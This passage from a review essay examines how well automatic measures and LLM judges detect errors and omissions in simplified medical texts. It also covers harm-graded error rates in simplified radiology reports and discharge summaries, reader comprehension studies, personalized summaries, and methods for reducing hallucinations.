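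The high scores in the first column probably overstate what these measures can do, because a summary in which every sentence is false is much easier to recognize than one with a single error. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in the first test because it wrote the false sentences. On FareBio, PlainQAFact did worse than every other measure except DAE. You and Guo attribute this to the dataset, which has only 33 non-factual summaries and no labels for errors in simplified sentences. Those faults are real, but they affect every measure in the comparison.

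An earlier test set, APPLS, also uses deliberately damaged human-written summaries, but the damage follows rules. One rule replaces the name of a disease or virus with a related but different one. You and Guo cite its finding that existing measures do not assess added information well and that prompted LLMs respond only weakly to false details. They also criticize APPLS because rules can't guarantee that the damaged text is coherent or plausible. When they tried the name-swapping rule on summaries from a wider range of journals, PlainQAFact did better than the other measures apart from LLM judges.

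### Ranking systems and judging single summaries

A measure can be good enough to compare two systems but useless for checking a single text. Joseph and colleagues tested measures for both uses on FactPICO, using the medical students' ratings. Besides DAE and the question-answering measures, they included AlignScore, which finds the passage of the abstract that best supports each summary sentence and averages the results. They also gave four LLMs the same questions and four-point scale as the students. In a variant, GPT-4 extracted the trial elements from the abstract and the summary, then rated each pair. The table shows Spearman correlations with the students' ratings across the 345 summaries.

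| Measure | Average rating | Comparator | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| QAFactEval | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, extracting elements first | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The three smaller LLMs had correlations of about 0.1 or less. In the small sample of explanations that Joseph and colleagues read, Mistral often assessed the abstract instead of the summary, and Llama-2 gave long arguments for the wrong conclusion. GPT-4's explanations mostly made sense, but some were too generous and overlooked critical errors.

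Most of the measures ranked the three systems in the same order as the students did, with Alpaca first, GPT-4 second and Llama-2 last. This agreement is weak evidence that the measures are accurate, because three systems can be ordered only six ways. Alpaca also mostly copied its source, so any measure that gives copied text high scores would rank it first. QAFactEval gave Alpaca's summaries 3.68 on a scale of 1 to 5 and GPT-4's 1.98, while the students rated them only 0.2 points apart on a four-point scale. Copying probably also raises the correlations in the table, since they pool the summaries of all three systems.

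Joseph and colleagues did not include the additions that the students had marked in this test, because checking them requires outside knowledge. The best correlation, 0.63, therefore shows how well GPT-4 judges the account of the trial, but not how well it detects the false or misleading additions in nearly a third of its own summaries.

### LLM judges and missing information

LLM judges have much more trouble with omissions than with false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). These judges seem like a natural replacement for the older measures because they can read both texts and have some medical knowledge. The study used clinical notes that AI programs write from recordings of consultations. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct version and one version with a single flaw. The flaw is a missing fact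 in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs an LLM judge of this kind.

Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs built on one GPT model. The designs varied in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They first measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below its correct counterpart, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50. Across the eight designs, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

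In practice a judge sees one note, without a correct version to compare it with. The design that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones. A yes-or-no judge asked to check for completeness as well as accuracy flagged more of the notes with an omission, about 40%, but also about 32% of the correct ones. The prompt made the judge flag more notes without making it better at telling them apart. Repeated votes and automatic rewriting of the prompt brought no usable improvement either.

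Fox and colleagues suggest that a model can compare a false statement with the source, while a missing statement leaves nothing to examine. They cite AbsenceBench, a test on documents outside medicine in which models saw an original and an edited version side by side. The models found insertions with F1 scores between 86% and 99.5%, but their performance fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. The difficulty with omissions may be specific to machines. In another study they cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of the omissions.

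Detection improved when Fox and colleagues asked whether specific facts were present in a note instead of asking what was missing. One model call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, a second discards weak items and grades the rest, and a third checks whether each fact appears in the note. Together, the three calls flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that told the model to work through the same steps, with room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

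Fox and colleagues built their test notes from lists of facts, which might give a method that lists facts an unfair advantage. They reply that a simpler procedure, with different prompts and a different model to extract facts, ordered the pairs about as well. A doctor reviewed ten notes on which the fact-listing procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the procedure on all ten, though the doctor was one of the paper's authors.

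The direction of this result probably holds for simplified text, since it appears both in clinical notes and in ordinary documents, but the percentages will probably differ. An abstract is much shorter than a consultation and is already in writing, which should make missing facts easier to find. However, a clinical note should record every important fact, while a simplified text is supposed to leave some out. One procedure that Fox and colleagues tried listed about 62 facts per consultation without sorting them by importance, and it flagged 98.7% of the correct notes. An unsorted list would flag nearly every plain language summary.

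Simplified text also tends to lose information by making it vague, which is harder to catch than leaving it out. In the study by Trienes and colleagues, GPT-4 still mentioned about three-quarters of the lost facts, but too vaguely. In the study of clinical notes, the best ordinary judge scored 0.69 when a fact was completely gone and 0.61 when a fragment of it remained. FactPICO gives slight evidence that listing facts first could help here too. Extracting the trial elements before rating them raised GPT-4's correlation with the students' ratings from 0.43 to 0.49 for the comparator, which summaries often left out, but lowered it slightly for the results.

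### Learning what matters from past summaries

A list of facts is only useful if we know which of them matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had a model learn this from summaries that doctors had already written. They used 5,000 hospital admissions, each with clinical notes and a doctor's short summary of the stay. An LLM labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the doctor's summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a smaller model on these labels to predict which sentences a doctor would include.

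To check a new summary, OmitEHR takes the model's 100 highest-ranked sentences from the notes and has an LLM check whether the summary covers each one. Sentences the summary doesn't cover become candidate omissions. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13.

Two doctors reviewed each method's top ten candidate omissions for 25 LLM-written summaries, without knowing which method had produced each candidate. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates (56.4%) as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71 (28.4%). For a version that used an LLM to judge importance, the figures were 83 (33.2%) and 17 (6.8%). The doctors often disagreed, so the results depend on who reviews the candidates. The doctors saw a short LLM-written note on the context of each candidate, which may have influenced them. The set contained no deliberately wrong candidates to test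 how readily they would approve one.

The review measured how many of the flagged omissions were real, but not how many real ones the method missed. On separate test data, the top 100 sentences contained only about half of those the LLM had labeled as appearing in the doctor's account. All the records came from internal medicine at one academic medical center, and the method needs a large archive of human-written summaries.

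A model that checks medical simplifications could be trained on Cochrane's abstracts and plain language summaries, but it would also learn the habits of the people who wrote the summaries. If the summaries often leave out the weaknesses of the trials, as the one on wrist fractures appears to, the model will learn not to report those weaknesses as missing.

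## Why accuracy matters more in medicine than in general readability work

Errors that automatic measures miss reach readers, and the damage they do depends on how readers use the text. A simplified news story usually affects what people believe. The argument for a stricter standard in medicine is that people who read a simplified account of a scan, a drug or a hospital stay may also act on it, by changing a dose, refusing an operation or skipping a follow-up appointment.

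1. Patients act on what they read, so a false statement can lead to a harmful decision as well as a false belief.
2. They can't check the simplified text, because the people who need it are the ones who can't read the original.
3. A change of a few words can reverse the decision that the original supports.
4. Researchers, publishers and hospitals owe lay readers an accurate account, in some cases by law.

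Small changes are easy to underestimate. Each of the invented examples below drops one detail.

| Detail | Original | Simplified | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Take one tablet a week | Take one tablet | The patient takes one a day, seven times the dose |
| Comparator | Pain fell by 30 points with the new drug and 29 with the old one | Pain fell by 30 points with the new drug | The patient switches to a drug that is hardly any better |
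| Population | Safe for children over two | Safe for children | A parent gives the medicine to a baby |
| Certainty | The shadow is probably harmless, but repeat the scan in six months | The shadow is harmless | The patient skips the second scan |

All four simplified versions keep the main idea, so each would probably count as a level 1 deletion under Devaraj and colleagues' scheme, the same grade as leaving out the titles of Curtis Mayfield's records.

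Williams concludes that the stakes make even a low hallucination rate unacceptable in communicating trial results, but the argument doesn't support going that far. Human writers make mistakes too, as in the Cochrane summary on surgical needles, so a ban on any error would also rule out summaries by experts. The stakes justify extra care over the details that decisions depend on, and make it necessary to compare the harm from errors with the harm from leaving patients to cope with the original text.

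### Legal and editorial duties

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, No 536/2014, has applied since January 2022. It requires the sponsor of a clinical trial (the company or institution responsible for it) to submit a summary of the results to an EU database within a year of the trial's end, whatever the results were. The sponsor must also submit a version that laypeople can understand. An annex lists what this version must contain, including who took part, the medicines under investigation, the adverse reactions and their frequency, and the overall results. Even a readable lay summary doesn't meet the requirement if it leaves out the participants or the side effects.

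Publishers' rules are less uniform. Many publishers now require a plain language summary with a research article, as Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) note in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* But *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found only 5.1% of leading health journals give authors written instructions for these summaries.

Cochrane publishes detailed guidance on writing its summaries. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) turned that guidance into a checklist of ten criteria, which include giving the key messages, reporting the results, describing the limitations of the evidence and stating how current the evidence is. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group each applied the checklist to the published summaries of 18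 reviews. They judged that the summary reported the results well enough in 22 of the 36 ratings, and the limitations in only 13.

The summary writers may not have followed the same guidance, as Ágústsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the low score for limitations is consistent with the simplified paragraph on wrist fractures, which left out the trials' weaknesses.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act requires hospitals to release medical records to patients immediately, and in the UK and the EU data protection law gives patients a right to see their records (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*). Doctors write most of these records for other doctors, so patients now receive many texts that were not written for them.

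### News written for reading practice

Newsela's editors write for pupils who are learning to read. These pupils need an article at the right level with a sound main point, and they can do without the titles of two records or the name of a creative director, so the editors deliberately cut a lot of detail. Even the shift in meaning in the article on fourth-graders' reading gives a child too positive a view of American schools, but the child has no decision to make that depends on it.

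In general readability work, lost detail is easier to tolerate than a false statement. A pupil who reads that "just one woman leads a major automobile company" has learned something untrue, and the sentence being easy to read makes this worse.

Errors in news can be as serious as medical ones when readers use a story to make a decision. A simplified flood report might omit which streets residents must evacuate, or a story about contaminated food might lose the batch number. An election report might give the wrong deadline for registering to vote. An error about a named person, such as reporting a charge as a conviction, can do lasting damage to that person even if they never read the text. The risk grows when the simplified version is a reader's only source of news, which may be true for some users of easy-language services such as NHK's in Japan.

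The risk from a factual error depends less on the text's subject than on whether readers will act on the text and can check it. A news story about a drug trial carries much the same risks as a simplified abstract of the trial, while a school text on how arteries work is closer to Newsela's other articles than to a letter from a cardiologist.

### Errors graded by harm

Few researchers have measured how much harm errors could do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. The best evidence comes from work on patient records and radiology reports, where four research groups have graded errors by their possible consequences.

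- Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries, the documents that hospital doctors write when a patient leaves. Twenty-five junior doctors reviewed the results, two for each summary.
- Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied notes that an LLM wrote from transcripts of visits to a family doctor. These notes are for doctors and are not simplifications. The researchers called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrected it.
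- Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies of LLMs that rewrote radiology reports for patients.
- Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026), in their own *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, compared three models on 60 fictional German reports. They counted an error as potentially harmful if, for example, it turned one disease into another.

| Text | Unit | Any error | Potentially harmful error |
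|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries, GPT-4 | 100 reviews | 46% | 18% |
| Doctors' notes, hallucinations | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 1.47% | 0.65% |
| Doctors' notes, omissions | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts | 3.45% | 0.58% |
| Radiology reports, combined studies | Reports | 7.2% (13 studies) | 0.9% (2 studies) |
| Radiology reports, Mixtral | 60 reports | – | 10% |
| Radiology reports, Llama 3 | 60 reports | – | 8.3% |
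| Radiology reports, GPT-4o | 60 reports | – | 0% |

The rates for doctors' notes look far lower than the others because they are calculated per sentence. The 450 notes averaged 29 sentences each, so there was about one major hallucination for every five notes. Hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations.

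The 1.47% figure is also an average over 18 prompts and set-ups, each used to write 25 notes. One set-up, which broke the transcript into short facts before writing the note, led to 25 major hallucinations, while another led to only one. Most of the researchers worked for the London company Tortus AI and were testing their own system, according to the 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues.

In the discharge study, 54 of the 100 reviews gave the summary full marks for accuracy. The two reviewers of each summary agreed on whether it deserved full marks only 48% of the time, while giving full marks at random at the same overall rate would have produced about 50% agreement (0.54² + 0.46²). These figures imply that, of the 50 summaries, 14 received full marks from both reviewers, 26 from only one, and 10 from neither, so at least one doctor found a fault in 36. Even doctors who regularly write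 such documents are evidently unreliable at judging whether a particular summary is accurate.

Of the 46 reviews that reported an inaccuracy, 24 involved omissions and only 4 involved hallucinations. But Zaretsky and colleagues worry more about hallucinations, because a patient who receives the simplified version also receives the original, which contains whatever was left out. This assumes the patient can read the original, yet they cite research in which up to 88% of discharge instructions were not readable for the patients who received them. Their own data don't support their greater concern about hallucinations either. Only one of the 18 reviews that raised a safety concern involved a hallucination, a statement that the patient had come to hospital with chest pain.

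Some of the other safety concerns came from misleading wording rather than clear omissions or inventions. In one patient's summary, doctors "gave water pills for heart problems". A reviewer pointed out that this could sound like a flare-up of heart failure, when the patient had only resumed medicines they already took at home. Each part of the sentence may be defensible, but a patient could infer a diagnosis that nobody had made.

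The researchers suspect that their own instructions caused many of the omissions, because they had refined the prompt for readability and limited each summary to one page. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level fell from eleventh grade to sixth. Joseph and colleagues reported a similar trade-off between simplicity and accuracy on trial abstracts.

Doctors in the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined gave the simplified radiology reports an average of 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy. They were less sure that the reports could do no harm, scoring them 3.79. The review's conclusion that LLMs can make reports more accessible "without compromising clinical accuracy" is hard to reconcile with a clinically significant error in about one report in 100, though that rate is uncertain because it rests on 38 faulty reports in two studies. The 7.2% rate for errors of any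 kind gives small studies relatively heavy weight. In a simple count of the same reports, 353 of 7,774 (4.5%) had errors.

The risk of harmful errors depends a good deal on the model. In the study by Proff and colleagues, GPT-4o made no potentially harmful errors in 60 reports, though with so few reports its true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Mixtral made such errors in 6 of the reports and Llama 3 in 5, but the hospital could run both on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

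In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, a smaller study of 20 cardiology discharge summaries, medical experts agreed that GPT-4o's simplified text was harmless in 83% of ratings when the model received the whole summary at once, and in 88% when it received one section at a time. All of these grades are doctors' opinions about the harm an error might cause. The researchers did not follow patients to see whether any were harmed.

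### What readers understand and notice

Simplified records help patients. The digest service 2 Minute Medicine reports a randomized study by Kumar and colleagues in which each participant read four discharge notes, two in the original and two that GPT-4 had simplified. The notes covered heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a complication of diabetes. Participants scored 1.2 points higher on a set of four multiple-choice questions when they read the simplified notes, and they felt more confident. The gains were larger among Black and Hispanic participants and among people who knew less about health.

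The result probably shows GPT-4 near its best, because the researchers had chosen one representative note for each illness and the prompts that gave the most readable and complete translations. Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. A higher score also shows only that the plain versions conveyed the points the questions covered, not that everything else in them was right.

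Guo and colleagues compared LLM summaries with human-written ones instead of with the originals. They took 50 scientific abstracts with plain language summaries written by people and asked an LLM to write six more versions of each, using prompts that stressed different qualities, such as simplicity or faithfulness. The 150 participants, who had no medical training, rated the summaries and answered the same multiple-choice questions whichever version they read.

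Readers rated the LLM versions about as highly as the human ones, and readability formulas scored the LLM versions as easier. But readers of the human-written summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. The questions were the same for both versions, so an LLM version that omitted or blurred a point would have lowered its readers' scores. The two studies are compatible, because GPT-4's text can be much clearer than a hospital record while an LLM summary is still less informative than a good human one.

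Ágústsdóttir and colleagues, who used ratings alone, reached a more favourable verdict on LLMs. They compared the 18 published Cochrane summaries already mentioned with 18 that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the same reviews' abstracts. Their non-inferiority trial tested whether ChatGPT-4o was worse than the human authors by more than a set margin of one point on a ten-point scale. Eleven laypeople and the two Cochrane editors, who were also co-authors of the study, rated the summaries without knowing who had written them.

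ChatGPT-4o's median scores were one point higher than those of the human-written summaries for information and detail, and two points higher for readability. Raters considered 64% of its summaries good enough to publish with the review, compared with 36% of the human-written ones. It also described the limitations of the evidence adequately in 23 of 36 ratings, compared with 13 for the human authors.

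None of the ten criteria covered whether each statement agreed with the review, so the trial did not test accuracy directly. A rater could have given full marks to a fluent summary with a wrong number. The researchers had seen invented, missing and altered content in summaries from early versions of their prompt, and kept refining it until the results looked accurate. They did not report a count of errors in the 18 summaries they then tested.

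Readers' ratings are a weak sign of quality. Guo and colleagues found that people who rated a summary as more faithful tended to understand it only slightly better. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a comprehension score 0.048 higher, or about five percentage points if the score runs from 0 to 1. Of the ten automatic measures they tested, including SARI, the only one that predicted comprehension was based on questions and answers.

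In the study by Proff and colleagues, laypeople rated the understandability of Llama 3's reports at 4.3 out of 5 and GPT-4o's at 4.4, although Llama 3 made potentially harmful errors in 8.3% of the reports and GPT-4o in none. The ratings did not measure accuracy, because the laypeople were not asked about it and had little chance of spotting a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that chose its software by patient ratings would have little reason to prefer the safer model.

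Laypeople may also disagree with experts about which reports are fit for release. An unsigned digest on the medical education site Omnicuris describes a rubric for simplified radiology reports. A report fails the rubric and is withheld if it gets the lowest grade for clarity, content, certainty or tone, but not if it is merely wordy. When 80 laypeople judged 480 reports, their opinions about release matched the rubric's result in 73.5% of cases. In an earlier, smaller test, agreement with the rubric was 91.2% for laypeople and 95.8% for radiologists.

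### Personalized summaries

An LLM can also write a different summary for each reader. In the RELAY study, Chan and colleagues tested whether this helps people without medical training who are reading about common causes of death such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes. Fifty participants completed all stages. Each read about six Cochrane reviews, with one kind of summary for half of the reviews and another kind for the rest.

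For the first three reviews, participants read the published summary by the review's authors or editors. For the other three, they first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract. The system then used the abstract and the conversation to write a new summary for that reader, without access to the published one. After each summary, participants answered comprehension questions selected by medical annotators. They also rated the text on nine scales, including simplicity, faithfulness and how well it suited them.

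Readers scored an average of 9.03 out of 12 on comprehension with the published summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones, a difference of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalized summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. Readers also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine scales. Their average rating for faithfulness rose from 4.05 to 4.28 out of 5, although they had no dependable way to judge it.

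Across the 50 participants, no correlation between ratings and comprehension was larger than 0.08 in either direction. This seems to conflict with the result of Guo and colleagues, but a sample of 50 can't rule out a modest link, since a correlation of 0.08 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.20 to 0.35. Guo and colleagues also had several hundred ratings and adjusted for differences between readers and between abstracts. In both studies, readers' satisfaction was at best a weak indicator of what they had understood.

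Factors other than personalization may have raised the scores. Everyone read the published summaries first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The personalized summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, and their readers had already discussed the abstract. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They found no significant improvement across the three personalized summaries, which is some evidence against a steady practice effect.

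Eight of the 13 people whose scores fell lost only one point. The other five had first scored about 11 out of 12, so they had more room to fall than to rise. Chan and colleagues read these five people's conversations and found three ways the chatbot may have misled them.

- One person asked about ways of putting health programmes into practice in childcare centres. The chatbot described what such programmes usually include, while the review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The reader then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions.
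- Another asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant. This reader later missed questions about the results and side effects of treatment.
- A third asked about two cough medicines, acetylcysteine and carbocysteine. The chatbot stressed that doctors recommend them for children over two, while the comprehension question was about safety concerns in children under two. The reader chose the older group.

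The reply about cough medicines was partly right, so a check of individual statements might have passed it even though its emphasis was misleading. Five conversations can't establish that the chatbot caused the lower scores, but they show how a reader can misunderstand a review without reading a clearly false sentence.

Chan and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate experiment. Five LLMs wrote summaries with and without information about the reader. Some prompts listed the reader's survey answers, and others contained a short first-person life story based on them. Four further methods used earlier reading by the same person or similar people.

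A program split each summary into individual claims. GPT-5.2 scored faithfulness by comparing each claim that restated the abstract with the abstract, and factuality by comparing each added explanation with five passages retrieved from PubMed. A supported claim scored 1, a partly supported one 0.5 and an unsupported one 0. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Faithfulness: general / list / life story | Factuality: general / list / life story |
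|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 / 0.952 / 0.923 | 0.642 / 0.509 / 0.488 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 / 0.940 / 0.918 | 0.671 / 0.515 / 0.582 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 / 0.935 / 0.923 | 0.606 / 0.505 / 0.589 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 / 0.938 / 0.930 | 0.628 / 0.550 / 0.530 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 / 0.865 / 0.864 | 0.596 / 0.456 / 0.534 |

Both scores fell for every model under every method of personalization, including the four missing from the table. For GPT-5.2, a list of the reader's answers raised the share of the reader's questions that the summary addressed from 0.425 to 0.564. It also doubled the shortfall in faithfulness from 2.4 to 4.8 points out of 100, meaning that slightly more of the summary had no support in the abstract.

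A true explanation gets no credit if the five retrieved passages don't cover it, so a factuality score of 0.642 doesn't mean that a third of the explanations were false. Explanations tailored to one reader may be more specific, which would make a supporting passage harder to find, so the fall in factuality could be partly a fault of the test. The judge itself was fairly reliable and agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 91% of 77 claims.

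A few personalized summaries also reinforced biased ideas about a protected group, mainly when small open models received a life story. The rate was highest for Qwen3, at 6.5% of summaries. GPT-5.2 also judged whether summaries were biased, but it agreed with medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries they reviewed.

The 50 participants had read different summaries from the ones in this experiment. RELAY therefore shows only that the same general approach can raise comprehension scores and lower accuracy, not that people understood more from less accurate text.

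### Is an inaccurate simplification worse than none?

Someone who can't follow a medical report usually knows it and can ask a doctor, but someone who reads a clear but false version has no reason to ask. This is the best argument for withholding simplified text that may contain errors. Evidence from readers gives it some support, since people felt more confident after reading plain versions and their ratings were a poor guide to quality. That confidence helps patients when the text is accurate, but it makes errors more dangerous.

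But unreadable text also does harm. Alabed and colleagues cite research in which patients who misunderstood their radiology reports became anxious or had unnecessary appointments, tests or hospital admissions. They also report that 40% of adults in the UK struggle with health information. Patients often already have the original report, because the law entitles them to it. Of the 128 people who filled in RELAY's first survey, 42% used AI tools to look for health information. If a hospital supplies no plain version, many patients can paste the report into a chatbot and get one that nobody at the hospital has seen.

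A simple calculation shows when a simplified text does less harm than the original. Let *u* be the share of patients who seriously misunderstand the original, and *v* the share who would seriously misunderstand an accurate simplification. Let *e* be the share of simplifications with a harmful error, and *k* the harm of being misled by such an error relative to the harm of an ordinary misunderstanding. If every harmful error misleads its reader, simplification does less harm on average when

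*v* + *k* × *e* < *u*.

The numbers here and in the table are illustrative. Suppose 200 in 1,000 patients seriously misunderstand the original and 120 would misunderstand an accurate simplification. The table gives the total harm per 1,000 patients, counted in ordinary misunderstandings, which is 200 for the original.

| Harmful errors in | An error is as bad as a misunderstanding (*k* = 1) | An error is five times as bad (*k* = 5) |
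|---|---|---|
| 1% of texts | 130 | 170 |
| 10% of texts | 220 | 620 |

If 1% of simplified texts contain harmful errors, which is close to the combined rate for radiology reports, simplification does less harm than the original even when each error is five times as bad as a misunderstanding. At 10%, Mixtral's rate, it does more harm than the original in both columns. Whether an inaccurate simplification is worse than none therefore depends on the error rate, the severity of the errors and how well patients understand the original.

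Under these assumptions, the break-even error rate is 1.6% when *k* is 5. Most existing studies are too small to show that a system's error rate is below such a threshold. To be reasonably sure the rate is under 1.6%, a hospital would need about 190 reports in a row without a harmful error (3 divided by 0.016). Proff and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 60 reports.

The balance of benefit and risk also differs from patient to patient, which an average over all patients does not show. A nurse who reads her own scan report gains little from a plain version, so even a rare error may outweigh the benefit. A patient with little health knowledge has the most to gain, as the results of Kumar and colleagues suggest, but may also be the least able to notice a mistake.

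Expected harm doesn't account for responsibility. A hospital that gives a patient a false statement causes the misunderstanding more directly than one that gives the patient an accurate report they can't follow. That may justify giving errors extra weight, meaning a larger *k* in the calculation, but it doesn't justify ignoring patients who misunderstand the original, particularly when the hospital knows that most patients will.

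A mistake in a simplified scan report affects one patient, but one in a published summary of a Cochrane review or clinical trial can mislead every reader. An expert check costs roughly the same for either text, so it costs far less per reader for the published summary.

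## Ways of preventing and catching errors

Expert checking is the last and most expensive safeguard before a simplified text reaches readers. Developers can also prevent or catch errors earlier by changing a model's training data, how it generates text, or how a program processes its draft.

### Better references

Systems learn many of their deletions and insertions from human-written references, so one remedy is to clean the references. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) tested this on summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient. The researchers marked every unsupported statement in 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on summaries without hallucinations reduced its average number of hallucinations from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, and its summaries kept the relevant information. Putting clean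 examples in GPT-4's prompt, without any training, reduced its average from 0.70 to 0.40.

Both reductions are about 40%, but the choice of model mattered more. GPT-4 with uncleaned examples made fewer than half as many unsupported statements as Llama 2 trained on clean ones. This kind of cleaning also works only on insertions, because removing a doctor's unsupported sentence doesn't restore anything the doctor left out.

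Some references look faulty only because an editor moved a detail to a neighbouring sentence. Devaraj and colleagues suggest giving the system the surrounding document, or rewriting each source sentence to make sense alone before simplifying it, but they tested neither method. For example, the Newsela sentence about parents who "could not afford" their son's classes would be rewritten to say who the parents were. Neither method would help with details that an editor cut from the article altogether, and the changes in length suggest that such cuts are common.

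### Entailment as a training signal

An accurate simplification should follow logically from its source. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Dynamic Multi-Level Multi-Task Learning for Sentence Simplification*, tried to teach this to a recurrent network by alternately training it on simplification, on writing a sentence that follows from a given sentence (about 300,000 pairs from existing entailment datasets), and on paraphrasing (5.3 million pairs).

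Each task had its own network, and a penalty kept parts of the networks similar. For simplification, training minimized

loss = −log *P*(*Y* | *X*) + λ‖*θ* − *φ*‖,

where *X* is the source, *Y* the reference, *θ* the shared part of the simplification network, *φ* the matching part of the other network, and λ the weight of the penalty. The simplification network shared its more abstract layers with the entailment network and its layers for words and grammar with the paraphrasing network.

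People then rated 200 Newsela outputs from 1 to 5. Adequacy means how much of the source's meaning the output keeps.

| Version | Fluency | Adequacy | Simplicity | Average | Identical to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 4.97 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.29 | 0% |
| Simplification training only | 4.61 | 3.94 | 3.99 | 4.18 | 10.7% |
| All three tasks | 4.73 | 3.18 | 4.62 | 4.18 | 2.4% |

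In this work, the extra tasks lowered adequacy by 0.76 points compared with the same system without them. Simplicity and fluency rose enough to leave the average of the three ratings unchanged. Devaraj and colleagues correctly note that the work did not test factual accuracy, but they also describe it as improving all three ratings.

Guo and colleagues argue that adequacy ratings favour outputs that copy the source, and their basic system copied more. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the human references scored 4.08 without copying any source sentence exactly.

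A more likely reason is that a sentence can follow from its source and omit most of it. One Newsela source says that northern states did not allow slavery, but that escaped slaves "were returned to their owners as property", so a man named Henson would have to flee to Canada. The three-task system kept only the statement that northern states did not allow slavery, as did the human reference. This follows from the source, but a reader would conclude that Henson was safe in the north. Entailment training discourages insertions and contradictions but not deletions, which it may encourage. The study can't separate the effect of entailment training from that of paraphrasing, because the raters saw only the system trained on all three tasks.

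Rewarding a model for simplicity alone can also make its output less accurate. *RephQA* (2025) trained language models to answer public health questions, with a reward based on readability scores. The answers became easier to read, but the models often did worse on a multiple-choice test of accuracy, and some of the simpler answers lacked key facts.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a newer method in which a detector marks unsupported passages in a draft, the model revises them, and training teaches the model to prefer the faithful version. One detector, MedCat, links medical terms in the source and the draft to standard vocabularies, so it can flag both missing and invented conditions. It can't detect when a claim applies the right terms to the wrong patients.

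### Rewriting one sentence at a time

PLABA's sentence-by-sentence format lets readers trace each plain sentence to the original and see where a sentence was dropped. Ondov and colleagues chose it partly so that readers could learn the technical terms and check that the two versions agree.

Linking each simplified sentence to its source sentence helps doctors and editors more than patients who can't follow the original. A doctor or editor can check one pair of sentences at a time without searching the abstract for each claim. These patients could notice that a number or a drug name had changed, but probably not that "no difference" had become "not enough evidence".

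Simplifying text one sentence at a time can also introduce errors. The model may invent the next sentence, as text-davinci-003 did in the abstract on neck and shoulder pain. It can drop a qualifier from a sentence as easily as in any other format.

A narrower approach is to replace only the difficult terms and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Ondov and colleagues added this task in 2024, using 400 abstracts in which annotators had marked 10,314 expert terms, about 26 per abstract. Systems struggled to find the terms a lay reader would not know and to decide whether to replace, explain or omit them. LLMs did better at writing the replacements, which raters judged accurate, complete and simple, but not brief. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which terms need changing. The annotators' choices matched with an F1 of only 0.52, and the mismatches often arose because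 annotators had marked slightly different stretches of text.

### Retrieval of medical literature

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Williams added this step to the summaries of registered trials described earlier. For each trial, the program searched 13,746 trial-linked PubMed abstracts and ranked them by similarity to the trial's title and description. It gave extra weight to abstracts that mentioned the same drug or disease and put the top ten in the prompt. Williams instructed the models to use the abstracts as background and to add nothing that was missing from the trial record.

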